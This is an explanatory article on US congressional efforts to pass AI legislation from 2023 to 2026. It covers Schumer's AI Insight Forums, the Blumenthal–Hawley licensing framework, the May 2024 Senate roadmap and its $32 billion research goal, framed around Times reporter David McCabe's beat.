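# David McCabe's reporting on Congress and AI legislation, from Schumer's AI forums to 2026

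## McCabe's beat at The New York Times and the AI debate of early 2023

David McCabe is an American journalist who covers technology policy in Washington for *The New York Times*. His beat is the effort by Congress, regulators and courts to check the largest technology companies. Since 2023 it has overlapped with a debate over whether the United States should have a comprehensive AI law, meaning a single federal statute that sets binding rules for many uses of artificial intelligence rather than addressing one harm. Members of Congress have held hearings on the idea, met privately with industry leaders, published a policy report and introduced many bills, but as of December 2026 they had not passed such a law.

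McCabe came to the Times from Axios and had earlier covered technology policy and breaking news at *The Hill*. Times editors Ellen Pollock and Pui-Wing Tam announced the hire in August 2019, in a note reproduced in Roush's *NY Times hires McCabe to cover tech policy* (2019). They praised him for noticing early that opinion was turning against the technology companies, and for a scoop on the White House's attempts to calm those companies' fears about trade. He would join Cecilia Kang, who already covered the same beat. The editors listed antitrust, privacy, hate speech and misinformation as the current issues, but did not mention AI.

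By 2023 AI was plainly part of the beat, but it is hard to tell which of the paper's AI stories McCabe wrote. Secondary listings do not confirm his byline on the three Times reports most directly about federal AI rules, which covered the White House's AI initiatives (4 May 2023), Microsoft's call for regulation (25 May 2023) and the Senate's AI roadmap (15 May 2024). Nor do they confirm it on any story about Congress and AI from 2025 or 2026. The Benton Institute (2023), which indexes news about communications policy, listed the Microsoft story by headline without naming an author. McCabe may have written these stories, but it is safer to credit them to the paper.

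Prowly's *David McCabe*, an entry in a commercial database of journalists, lists eleven of his articles from about the spring and early summer of 2025. Nearly all are about antitrust, mainly the government's cases against Google, and one is about TikTok. Only one headline mentions AI, "Why the A.I. Race Could Be Upended by a Judge's Decision on Google", and that article concerns a court, not Congress. The sample is small and comes from a few months with many antitrust hearings, so it doesn't rule out work on Congress at other times.

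The Times also divided its AI coverage among many reporters. Kang and Adam Satariano wrote the paper's March 2023 report on how little Congress understood the technology, and Kang wrote the main report on the Senate's first AI forum that September. In 2026 the paper reported that the Trump administration was considering government review of powerful models before their release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* names Tripp Mickle, Julian E. Barnes, Sheera Frenkel and Dustin Volz as the story's reporters.

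Even a confirmed byline would reveal little about what McCabe thinks. A news report is evidence of what happened, what people with a stake in it told the reporter, and what editors thought worth printing. If a company president calls for regulation in a Times story, that opinion is the president's. Reporters do choose whom to call and which remark to put first, and someone who read many of their stories might find a pattern in those choices, but editors share in them and usually write the headlines. Columnists such as Kevin Roose can argue in their own voice. Roose described an AI "arms race" in the Times in February 2023, and Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* (2023) repeats that description. McCabe is a news reporter, and reading a position on AI law into his coverage would be guesswork.

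The Times has its own interest in these companies. In December 2023, the Times Company sued Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement in federal court in Manhattan (The New York Times, *Complaint*, 2023). Readers of the paper's later stories on either company have reason to keep the suit in mind. It was filed too late to affect the coverage of spring 2023, and it is not evidence of any reporter's views.

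### How a bill becomes law, and why technology bills seldom do

A member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber's leaders refer it to a committee with authority over the subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. Usually it does none of these, and the bill dies. Fortune (2024) found that members had introduced many AI bills, but that they had stalled in subcommittees. A bill that leaves committee still needs time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders control. The House can then pass it by a simple majority.

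The Senate works differently because its rules set no general limit on debate. Opponents can block a final vote on a bill by talking, or more often by threatening to, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 votes when no seats are vacant. A bill needs only a majority to pass, but most contested bills need 60 supporters to reach a final vote. In 2023 the Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats, so an AI bill with only their support would have been nine votes short. It would also have needed to pass the House, where Republicans held the majority.

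Both chambers must also approve a bill in identical form before it goes to the president for signature or veto, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explained to clients during the AI fight of 2025. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that have not become law when a two-year Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors have to start again.

Certain budget bills are exempt from the filibuster, though senators can strip out provisions that have no real bearing on spending or revenue. Sponsors can also attach a measure to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Both routes suit a short provision better than a long regulatory code. A comprehensive AI law is also harder to pass because it touches consumer protection, civil rights, defence and employment, so several committees can each claim part of it.

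Privacy law is the nearest precedent, and a discouraging one. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a general data privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2, a rare level of agreement across parties. But the bill never reached a vote of the full House. Californians, including then-Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would weaken their state's stronger protections through preemption, the rule by which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. The dispute over preemption later returned, almost unchanged, in the debate on AI. In November 2026, *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) still listed comprehensive privacy legislation among the things Congress ought to pass.

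Bills to limit the platforms' power also failed. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest companies from favouring their own products on their marketplaces and search engines. It cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2022 by 16 votes to 6, with bipartisan support, but Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, never brought it to the floor. Checks on these companies came instead from courts applying generations-old antitrust laws, which helps explain why so many of the McCabe stories listed by Prowly involve judges. Congress did pass a law in 2024 ordering TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, but that law addressed a single threat and passed as part of a foreign aid package.

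### Congress in spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months members of both parties were saying that Congress had to do something about AI. In March 2023, Kang and Satariano reported that few lawmakers understood what they were proposing to regulate. Many lawmakers said much the same of themselves. In The New Republic's *Congress Is Racing to Catch Up With Artificial Intelligence*, Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that everybody was trying to get educated as fast as possible. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, talked about teaching colleagues how advanced the technology already was. Don Beyer, a House Democrat from Virginia, was studying for a master's degree in machine learning.

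Ignorance was a real obstacle, but not the only one. Members of Congress had argued about privacy for years, knew the subject tolerably well, and still passed nothing. Several people interviewed by The New Republic pointed to difficulties that more study would not remove. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that even specialists struggled to define AI because it kept changing. The European Union's draft law sorted uses of AI by risk and set stricter rules for the riskier ones. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat and a founder of the Senate's AI caucus, thought it a poor model for a chamber that needed 60 votes. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution expected the United States to proceed piece by piece, with rules that might fit each sector better but would arrive later and unevenly.

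Beyer hoped to pass smaller measures that year and build on them the next, calling it unrealistic, perhaps naïve, to expect a whole regulatory scheme at the outset. His example was a bipartisan bill to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, had one bill to make federal agencies appoint an official for emerging technologies and another to set up a task force that would review existing AI policy. The case for these modest proposals was mostly that narrow bills draw less opposition. Warner, by contrast, worried that Congress would let AI grow first and put off the rules until later, as it had with social media. Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on Warner's committee, doubted that legislation could keep up at all.

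The White House could move sooner because it took only steps that needed no new law. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and President Biden dropped in. In a press call beforehand, the White House (2023) said companies had a fundamental responsibility to make their products safe before releasing them. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the White House announced $140 million for seven new research institutes, promised draft guidelines on how federal agencies use AI, and said leading developers had agreed to let outsiders evaluate their models in public. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called this useful but insufficient because the companies knew the risks and each felt unable to slow down alone. His reasoning supports rules that bind all of the companies, which only Congress could write.

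Twelve days later, on 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for such rules in sworn testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable AI systems, hold them to safety standards and withdraw the licence from a developer that broke them. According to Treasury & Risk (2023), Altman and many of the senators agreed that the legislative process was too slow and too partisan to keep pace with AI, and that an agency would be better placed to set the rules. They had a point, since an agency can revise a technical standard without finding 60 Senate votes each time. But only an act of Congress could create a regulator with the power to license, so the proposal still had to go through the legislative process once.

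Microsoft took up the idea on 25 May, when its president, Brad Smith, gave a speech in Washington to an audience that included several members of Congress. The Times covered the speech that day. According to OODA Loop's summary of the Times report, Smith urged governments to "move faster" and companies to "step up". The five points of his plan asked for quite different things from government. The first, which did not require Congress to act, was to build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the dangers of AI systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had finished four months earlier. Microsoft suggested that the government use its own purchasing rules to spread the framework, and Smith asked Biden for an executive order to that effect.

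The second point was "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure. CNN described these as redundant circuit breakers that would let the operator of a power grid, for example, or the data centre running the model shut the system off. The third and most ambitious point was a legal framework that followed the layers of the technology. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* reported that this included new regulation and licensing for powerful foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. Smith wanted a new agency to administer the licences. He also suggested a version of finance's "Know Your Customer" rules, which require banks to check who their customers are, and NBC Philadelphia listed this among the suggestions for AI. The last two points, on transparency and on partnerships between government and industry,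 were less demanding. Smith promised an annual transparency report from Microsoft whatever Congress did.

Microsoft and OpenAI asked for the same regulator within ten days of each other, but this was weak evidence of a consensus because Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI. Licensing also costs large companies proportionally less than small ones, and a rule that only rich developers can satisfy protects them from competition. The proposal may still be right, since licensing is one of the few ways to regulate a dangerous product before it goes on sale, and aviation and medicine both depend on something like it. But the companies' interests gave senators reason to look hard at who would write the conditions.

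IBM opposed a new agency outright. In an op-ed on the day of Smith's speech, CNN reported, the company argued that every existing agency should regulate AI within its own field, because each understood its sector and how AI was likely to change it. A bank regulator does know more about lending than a new AI office would. But IBM's plan is weak on general-purpose models. Developers release these before anyone has decided whether to use them for lending, diagnosis or something else, so no single sector's regulator is clearly responsible for them. The plan did have a political advantage, because much of it could go ahead under existing laws.

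This was still unsettled at the end of May. Treasury & Risk considered the agency idea far from becoming legislation and recalled that calls to regulate social media had gone nowhere. By then, Schumer had announced a framework that would have companies submit their AI systems for review and testing, though The New Republic thought it unclear how much of it would end up in a bill. He decided that senators needed to hear from the industry and its critics before they wrote one, and began planning the closed-door AI Insight Forums, which ran from September to December.

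## Schumer's AI Insight Forums, September to December 2023

Schumer set out his plan on 21 June 2023, when he spoke at CSIS, a think tank in Washington that studies security and foreign policy. *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* listed his aims for AI policy, which he called the SAFE Innovation Framework, and introduced the AI Insight Forums, a new procedure for turning those aims into law.

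SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Schumer used "security" to mean protection against hostile states and criminals, and also protection for workers. He compared AI with globalisation, which had probably made the country richer while sending tens of millions of jobs overseas, and said Congress had been far too slow to help the people who lost out. Accountability meant that companies would have to answer for AI that exploited children or people with addictions, encouraged racial bias in hiring, or used artists' work without credit or pay. The foundations were those of democracy, above all elections, where he thought fabricated footage of candidates might appear as early as 2024. Explainability meant that users could find out in simple terms why a system gave one answer rather than another. Schumer conceded that even experts often couldn't explain this,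 and he wanted companies to find a way to do it without exposing their algorithms. He put innovation, his "north star", above all four aims.

These aims provided little basis for a statute. Schumer posed the hard choices in his speech as questions, such as how far the government should intervene and how to balance private AI systems against open ones. Jalonick (2023), in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*, reported for the Associated Press that Schumer gave no details of the legislation he had in mind. Because the aims were vague, Republicans could support them without conceding anything, but no company could have learned from them what it would have to do.

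Schumer said that members at a committee hearing give opening statements and then take five minutes each to ask about different issues, and that AI would have turned into something new by the time Congress acted in that way. Congress also had almost no legislative history on AI to draw on, unlike on labour and health care. He proposed to put developers, scientists, union leaders and advocates in one room to argue with one another, "doing years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still write the bills. Rounds, Heinrich and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would run the forums with him, and the four became known as the Senate AI working group. Jalonick noted that Senate leaders seldom take on this sort of work themselves.

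Schumer's complaint about hearings is fair, because five-minute turns leave little room for follow-up questions. But the 2022 privacy bill had failed over preemption and enforcement, which its opponents understood well, and better teaching could not settle that kind of conflict. His other purpose, to build agreement between the parties before anyone had a bill to fight over, was the better argument for the forums.

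### The first forum, 13 September

The first forum brought 22 guests to the Kennedy Caucus Room, where earlier senators had held hearings on the sinking of the Titanic and on Watergate. The guests included Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's Altman and Microsoft's founder Bill Gates. Those from outside the industry included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation; the civil rights leaders Janet Murguía and Maya Wiley; and Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

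According to a schedule obtained by Axios, the event would last at least six hours over two sessions. The four hosts would guide the questioning, and other senators could not make remarks or ask questions. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer then moderated a discussion.

The public's knowledge of the conversation comes from reports like Kang's in the Times, which relied on people who had been in the room, some of them anonymous, and on what the guests chose to say outside. The record is partial and weighted toward the famous guests. Kang's report, for example, opens with Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg.

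Musk spoke about danger to all of humanity. One of Kang's sources heard him warn that "all bets are off" if someone wipes out civilisation. He also said he had told Chinese officials that a sufficiently clever AI would end the Communist Party's rule. Raji responded by asking about the safety of self-driving cars, particularly those using Autopilot, a system from Musk's company Tesla that was already on the road and under scrutiny after several deaths. Musk did not reply.

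Zuckerberg argued for open-source AI, in which developers publish the underlying code for anyone to use, saying it spreads access beyond a few large firms. Gates and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried about the security risks of open-source AI. Pichai talked about AI's promise for health and energy, and afterwards urged the government to balance innovation with safeguards.

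Licensing divided the companies, as it had in May. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, spoke against licensing, while their source in the room noticed broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. Huang planned to tell senators to examine existing laws before passing new ones, according to Axios. Murguía wanted communities of colour to have a say before anyone wrote the rules, and Shuler asked for workers to be full partners.

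Schumer came out of the first forum "exhilarated". In the transcript *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, he said he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest had raised a hand. He also reported agreement that government should support both beneficial uses of AI and efforts to limit its harms, and said one person had estimated that $32 billion was needed.

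The show of hands got a good deal of attention but established very little, because the question didn't cover who should regulate, what they should forbid or what would happen to a company that disobeyed. Krishna could raise his hand while opposing a licence, and Huang could raise his while preferring existing laws.

### The nine forums and their guests

*US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, covers the whole series. The forums' dates, subjects and guest numbers follow.

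| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session on AI and the role of government | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | "High impact" uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
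| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly forty from civil society and fourteen from universities. The first session was much less balanced, as about 60 per cent of its guests were well-known figures from technology companies. The civil society count includes unions and civil rights groups, but also think tanks as far apart as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, and not all of these wanted more regulation. Unions supplied thirteen of the 127 guests at the first seven forums, and five of those guests attended the workforce session.

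The forum on national security was the least balanced. Three of its 21 guests came from civil liberties groups or unions: Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, and Matthew Biggs, who leads a union of engineers and technical workers. Ten, including the chief executives of Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI and Scale AI, worked for technology or defence companies, an investor or the aerospace trade association. Most of the others were former officials, retired officers or fellows of security think tanks.

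The mix of guests seems to have shaped the discussion. Schumer referred to China or its government eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, about building up AI for defence and intelligence. Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more public money. Some called for "big bets on AI", and Biggs objected that these would be bets with billions of taxpayers' dollars and needed strict oversight. Toomey complained that security agencies had raced to use AI while enforceable protections for civil liberties had "barely taken shape". The Brennan Center added in writing that existing rules exempted much of what those agencies did. According to Miller, the guests spent little time on the dangers of buying more military AI, or on whether the government should buy more at all.

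Although a session on military AI needs people who build it, companies with products to sell to the Pentagon were advising senators on how much the Pentagon should buy, with three people to argue the other side. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who attended, described the session more favorably, saying that responsible use was a condition throughout the conversation.

At the eighth forum, Schumer gave each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability they put on catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people at most mental tasks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He also noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. At the fourth forum, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued that some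 AI products, such as software that screens job candidates by analysing video, may not work for anyone, a problem that differs from bias and needs a different rule.

Young said in late November that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government. He may have seen so little because most of the forums never got as far as a draft bill, and people who agree that AI needs guardrails can quickly disagree once they see one in writing. Guests at the seventh forum did have a draft to discuss, the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness. The actors' union wanted it, but the film studios' association would not yet support it and wanted stronger protection for free speech first.

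Senators' attendance also fell. More than 65 attended the first forum. Apart from the hosts, Miller lists eleven senators who attended at least part of the two sessions on 8 November, two at the eighth forum and five at the ninth. Some decline was inevitable after a session that included Musk and Zuckerberg, and staff could attend in a senator's place. Still, the forums' main purpose was to educate the Senate, and by December most senators were not attending.

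### The dispute over closed doors

Critics objected to the guest list before the first forum had met. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023) quoted a post by Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, who called it the room to assemble when "staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". The campaign group Fight for the Future wanted more organisations representing Black, disabled and queer people. More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer that companies were doing most of the talking.

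Schumer answered that the group was balanced, with ethicists, unions, civil rights leaders and academics alongside the executives. That was true of the list as a whole, but hardly of the proportions at the first session. His claim was more accurate later in the autumn, when fewer executives attended. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, a guest at the fourth forum, was unhappy that the first was both unbalanced and the most visible, but she gave the organisers credit for the later ones.

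The secrecy was harder to defend. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to go to what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and asked why senators would take advice from monopolists and then shut the public out. Both wanted executives to answer senators in public. Most senators could not ask questions at the first forum. In a hearing, a senator can ask a chief executive about a particular product, the answer goes on the record, and a false one can have legal consequences.

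Schumer told Kang that he held the forums behind closed doors so that the debate would be "unvarnished" and nobody would "play to the press". There is some evidence that this helped. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected nothing from the first forum but said she learned a lot, and Miller found that guests at the fourth spoke more freely than witnesses usually do. The head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, was among those who benefited, and got a notable share of the time. But candour is less useful when nobody outside can compare what a company told the Senate with what it says elsewhere. Schumer could have addressed much of this objection by publishing transcripts after a delay. He told Kang that later forums would probably be public, but the series stayed private to the end.

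Schumer also insisted that the forums took nothing away from the committees. In his speech opening the first one, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he said senators would listen and learn and then "rely on our committees to lead the way". He kept to that plan, and after the last forum, on 6 December, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in and say what interested them. A week earlier, Schumer had said legislation was "months" away, "not days, not years". The working group published its recommendations in the roadmap in May 2024. Leaving the drafting to the committees respected their authority, but it also returned AI to the process that Schumer had called too slow in June 2023.

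### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley, its senior Republican, released a framework for AI laws on 8 September, five days before the first forum. Kang (2023) reported in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* that they drew their proposals from two hearings held that year, including the one at which Altman had endorsed licensing. On 12 September they discussed the framework in public with Microsoft's Brad Smith and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally. The ordinary hearings that Schumer thought inadequate had produced a more definite plan than his forums would by December.

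The outline that Senator Blumenthal's office published centred on licensing. Companies developing "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition would have to register with a new independent body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing their data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, a sensible answer to the worry that the largest companies might steer their own regulator.

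For harm that licensing did not prevent, the two senators wanted people to be able to sue AI companies over breaches of privacy or civil rights. They would have made clear that Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, did not protect AI companies. Developers would have to disclose essential information about training data and a model's limits, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate the model. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and to have a human review any important decision it made about them. The outline also called for export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia.

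This plan was more concrete than Schumer's four aims, and companies took sides on it. Microsoft backed licensing, while IBM and Google had argued against a new office. The outline did not define a sophisticated model or specify how much risk would lead a developer to lose its licence. Schumer, who could schedule a vote but had no text of his own, had not backed the outline or promised Blumenthal and Hawley a vote. Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a law firm's survey from that October, counted nearly three dozen hearings on AI in the two chambers since January and more than 30 bills, but found no consensus on substance or process.

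The two senators meant to turn the framework into legislation by the end of 2023, but parts of it instead appeared in two bills they introduced in 2025. The first, in July, covered personal data and the use of copyrighted works to train AI. The second, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, followed in September and is the closest successor to the licensing plan. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the Department of Energy would test advanced models, and developers could not release them commercially until they met its safety criteria. A developer that skipped the programme would face a fine of $1 million for every day its model was in use.

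That is effectively a licence, though a narrower one. The bill relies on an existing department instead of an independent body, and instead of "sophisticated" models it covers those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A clear threshold is easier to enforce, but it leaves out smaller systems in risky uses, including most facial recognition, which the 2023 framework had given as an example. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 Blumenthal and Hawley were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on the bill.

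## The Senate roadmap of May 2024 and the bills meant to follow

The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* on 15 May 2024, five months after the last forum. The document, usually called the roadmap, has 20 pages of text and an appendix listing the forums' guests. The group made recommendations to the Senate's committees and left each committee to decide whether to write a law, without drafting or outlining a bill itself.

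The roadmap settled, for the time being, that the Senate would not attempt a single AI statute. Earlier in May, Schumer had told an AI exposition in Washington that senators would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", as Miller, Lennett and Hendrix reported in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (2024). The lawyers Fechner, Shapanka and Klein observed in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (2024) that the roadmap does not "even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law.

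### What the senators recommended

The senators' recommendations were generally firmer on research money than on rules for companies. They gave a sum for research, named the agencies that should receive it and cited bills by number. For most of the possible rules, they asked committees to "consider", "explore" or "review" whether a rule was needed.

Privacy is the main exception. The group explicitly supported a strong, comprehensive federal privacy law and said it should address how much data companies may collect, how they secure it, what consent they need, what rights consumers have, and what data brokers may do. But this list leaves out preemption and enforcement, the two issues that had sunk the privacy bill of 2022, so a senator could agree with every item and still vote against any actual bill.

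On elections, the senators encouraged developers to label AI-generated content with watermarks or records of its origin, and asked companies to put protections in place before November. On jobs, they favoured retraining, easier immigration for skilled technical workers, and a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how many jobs automation destroys and creates. In a single paragraph on liability, they asked committees to consider whether developers, the businesses that use their systems, or end users needed clearer standards of responsibility for harm, but did not suggest an answer.

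The group was more definite about existing law, arguing that consumer protection and civil rights statutes already apply to AI. It said that where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, an opaque system "may be unacceptable". Strict enforcement of that principle could keep some products out of lending or hiring without any new AI statute. The senators asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and make sure regulators could get the information they needed. They also suggested considering a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour.

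The senators proposed weaker testing requirements than Altman, Microsoft or the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had. They urged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to work out what would justify *requiring* an evaluation before release, and to consider basing a developer's duties on what its model can do. They had also heard proposals to sort models by the computation used to train them or by their intended use. Capability is closest to what people worry about but the hardest of the three to measure, and the group accepted that regulators might need proxies in the meantime. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill uses a computing threshold as such a proxy.

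The roadmap's boldest ideas are in its national security section. The senators wanted a framework for deciding when to put export controls on powerful AI systems. They wanted another for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear weapons information. Classifying a commercial model would restrict its developer far more than a licence would. The senators also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and base a policy on the result.

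### The $32 billion

The roadmap's best-known number, $32 billion, predates ChatGPT. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created three years earlier, proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The commission's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) used as its baseline the roughly $1 billion that agencies had spent in fiscal 2020. Five annual doublings, starting with fiscal 2022, the first budget Congress had yet to write, would bring that to $32 billion in 2026.

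Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, was later a guest at two of Schumer's forums. According to Peterson's *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (2021), Schmidt and his deputy thought even their own total was probably too low. The commission had wanted part of the money to go through a new National Technology Foundation, to bring research from the laboratory to the market. The senators kept the sum but spread it over existing agencies. Their list included a backlog of building work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and unfunded programmes from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised semiconductor manufacturing.

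The senators also dropped the commission's 2026 deadline for reaching $32 billion a year. The Times included that date in its description of the goal, but the roadmap calls for the sum "as soon as possible", with emergency appropriations to fill the gap until ordinary budgets catch up. An annual spending target does not commit Congress to spending the money, because it has to vote on the funds again every year. Emergency spending can provide money quickly when the ordinary budget has no room. Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, explained that the senators needed this option because spending caps covered the next two fiscal years, which would make large increases very hard to get by the usual route.

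The two ideas were easy to confuse. On the Senate floor, Schumer spoke of "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding", which sounds like a single payment. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) gave the figure as $32 billion over three years, about a third of what three years at the recommended level would cost. At a press conference, Schumer said defence would need a similar additional amount. The roadmap gives no defence total, and the 2021 commission had asked for only $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research.

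The case for the public money is stronger than its muddled presentation suggests. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, but a company has little reason to pay for research that mostly benefits others. CSIS gives privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output) as examples.

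Congress did not provide the money the roadmap called for. Ambrose put non-defence AI research at about $3 billion in fiscal 2023, of which only $1.8 billion had AI as its core subject. CSIS estimated $3.3 billion for fiscal 2025, roughly a tenth of the goal. The roadmap's funding for industry, like its rules for the public, was only a promise.

### The Times report of 15 May

The Times covered the roadmap on the day of its release, under a headline that said the senators had proposed the money but deferred regulation. That judgment was fair, and outlets with quite different politics shared it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the document proposed no specific legislation, and Fortune wrote that the senators had "punted". The word "defer" needs some qualification because four senators cannot regulate anything by themselves, but they could have put their names to a draft, as Blumenthal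 and Hawley had done with their outline eight months earlier.

Schumer told the Times in an interview that AI was hard to regulate because it was changing so quickly, and that the group had not wanted to rush. On the same day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he named urgency as the first of three principles and warned that "the longer we wait, the bigger the gap becomes". The two positions are compatible, because detailed rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date, but a legislature that keeps waiting for the technology to settle falls behind. The agency that Altman proposed in 2023 was meant to avoid this problem, but the roadmap does not recommend creating one.

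The Times also contrasted the roadmap with the comprehensive AI law that the European Parliament had approved that March. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, written for privacy professionals, made the same comparison and found only "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the roadmap. Supporters of the roadmap accepted the contrast and thought it reflected well on the Senate. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called Europe a cautionary tale of strict rules adopted before anyone had thought enough about competitiveness.

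The Times sought criticism from Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and from Maya Wiley, the civil rights leader who had attended the first forum. Neither works for a technology company, which is relevant to a study of the Times's AI coverage that appeared three months later.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024. Barakat counted the people reporters mentioned or quoted, grouped them by sector, and examined how the articles framed those from outside the industry. Of the people quoted, 67 per cent worked in commercial technology, and the other 33 per cent came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Of the people mentioned, 61 per cent came from commercial technology and 3.5 per cent from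 civil society organisations. Barakat concluded that the industry's perspective disproportionately influenced the coverage.

The numbers are striking, but it is hard to know how much to conclude from them. Barakat does not give the number of articles in the sample or explain how the researchers chose them. There is also no baseline. Many stories about AI concern a company's product, lawsuit or new chief executive, and a reporter who covers those properly will quote people from companies. A better test of whether the share is disproportionate would compare stories of the same kind, such as those about legislation, or compare the Times with another newspaper.

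The May report falls outside the sample and doesn't fit the pattern on a simple count, since its interview was with a senator and its critics came from civil society. It comes closer to another of Barakat's findings, that people from outside the industry usually appear as sceptics, whatever their views. Kak and Wiley appeared as critics of the roadmap, and their own statements that week confirm that they were, so the framing was accurate. One article can't refute a finding about a whole quarter's coverage, but it does suggest that stories about Congress draw on different people than stories about chatbots, and that the 67 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to the paper's reporting on AI law.

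### Critics and defenders

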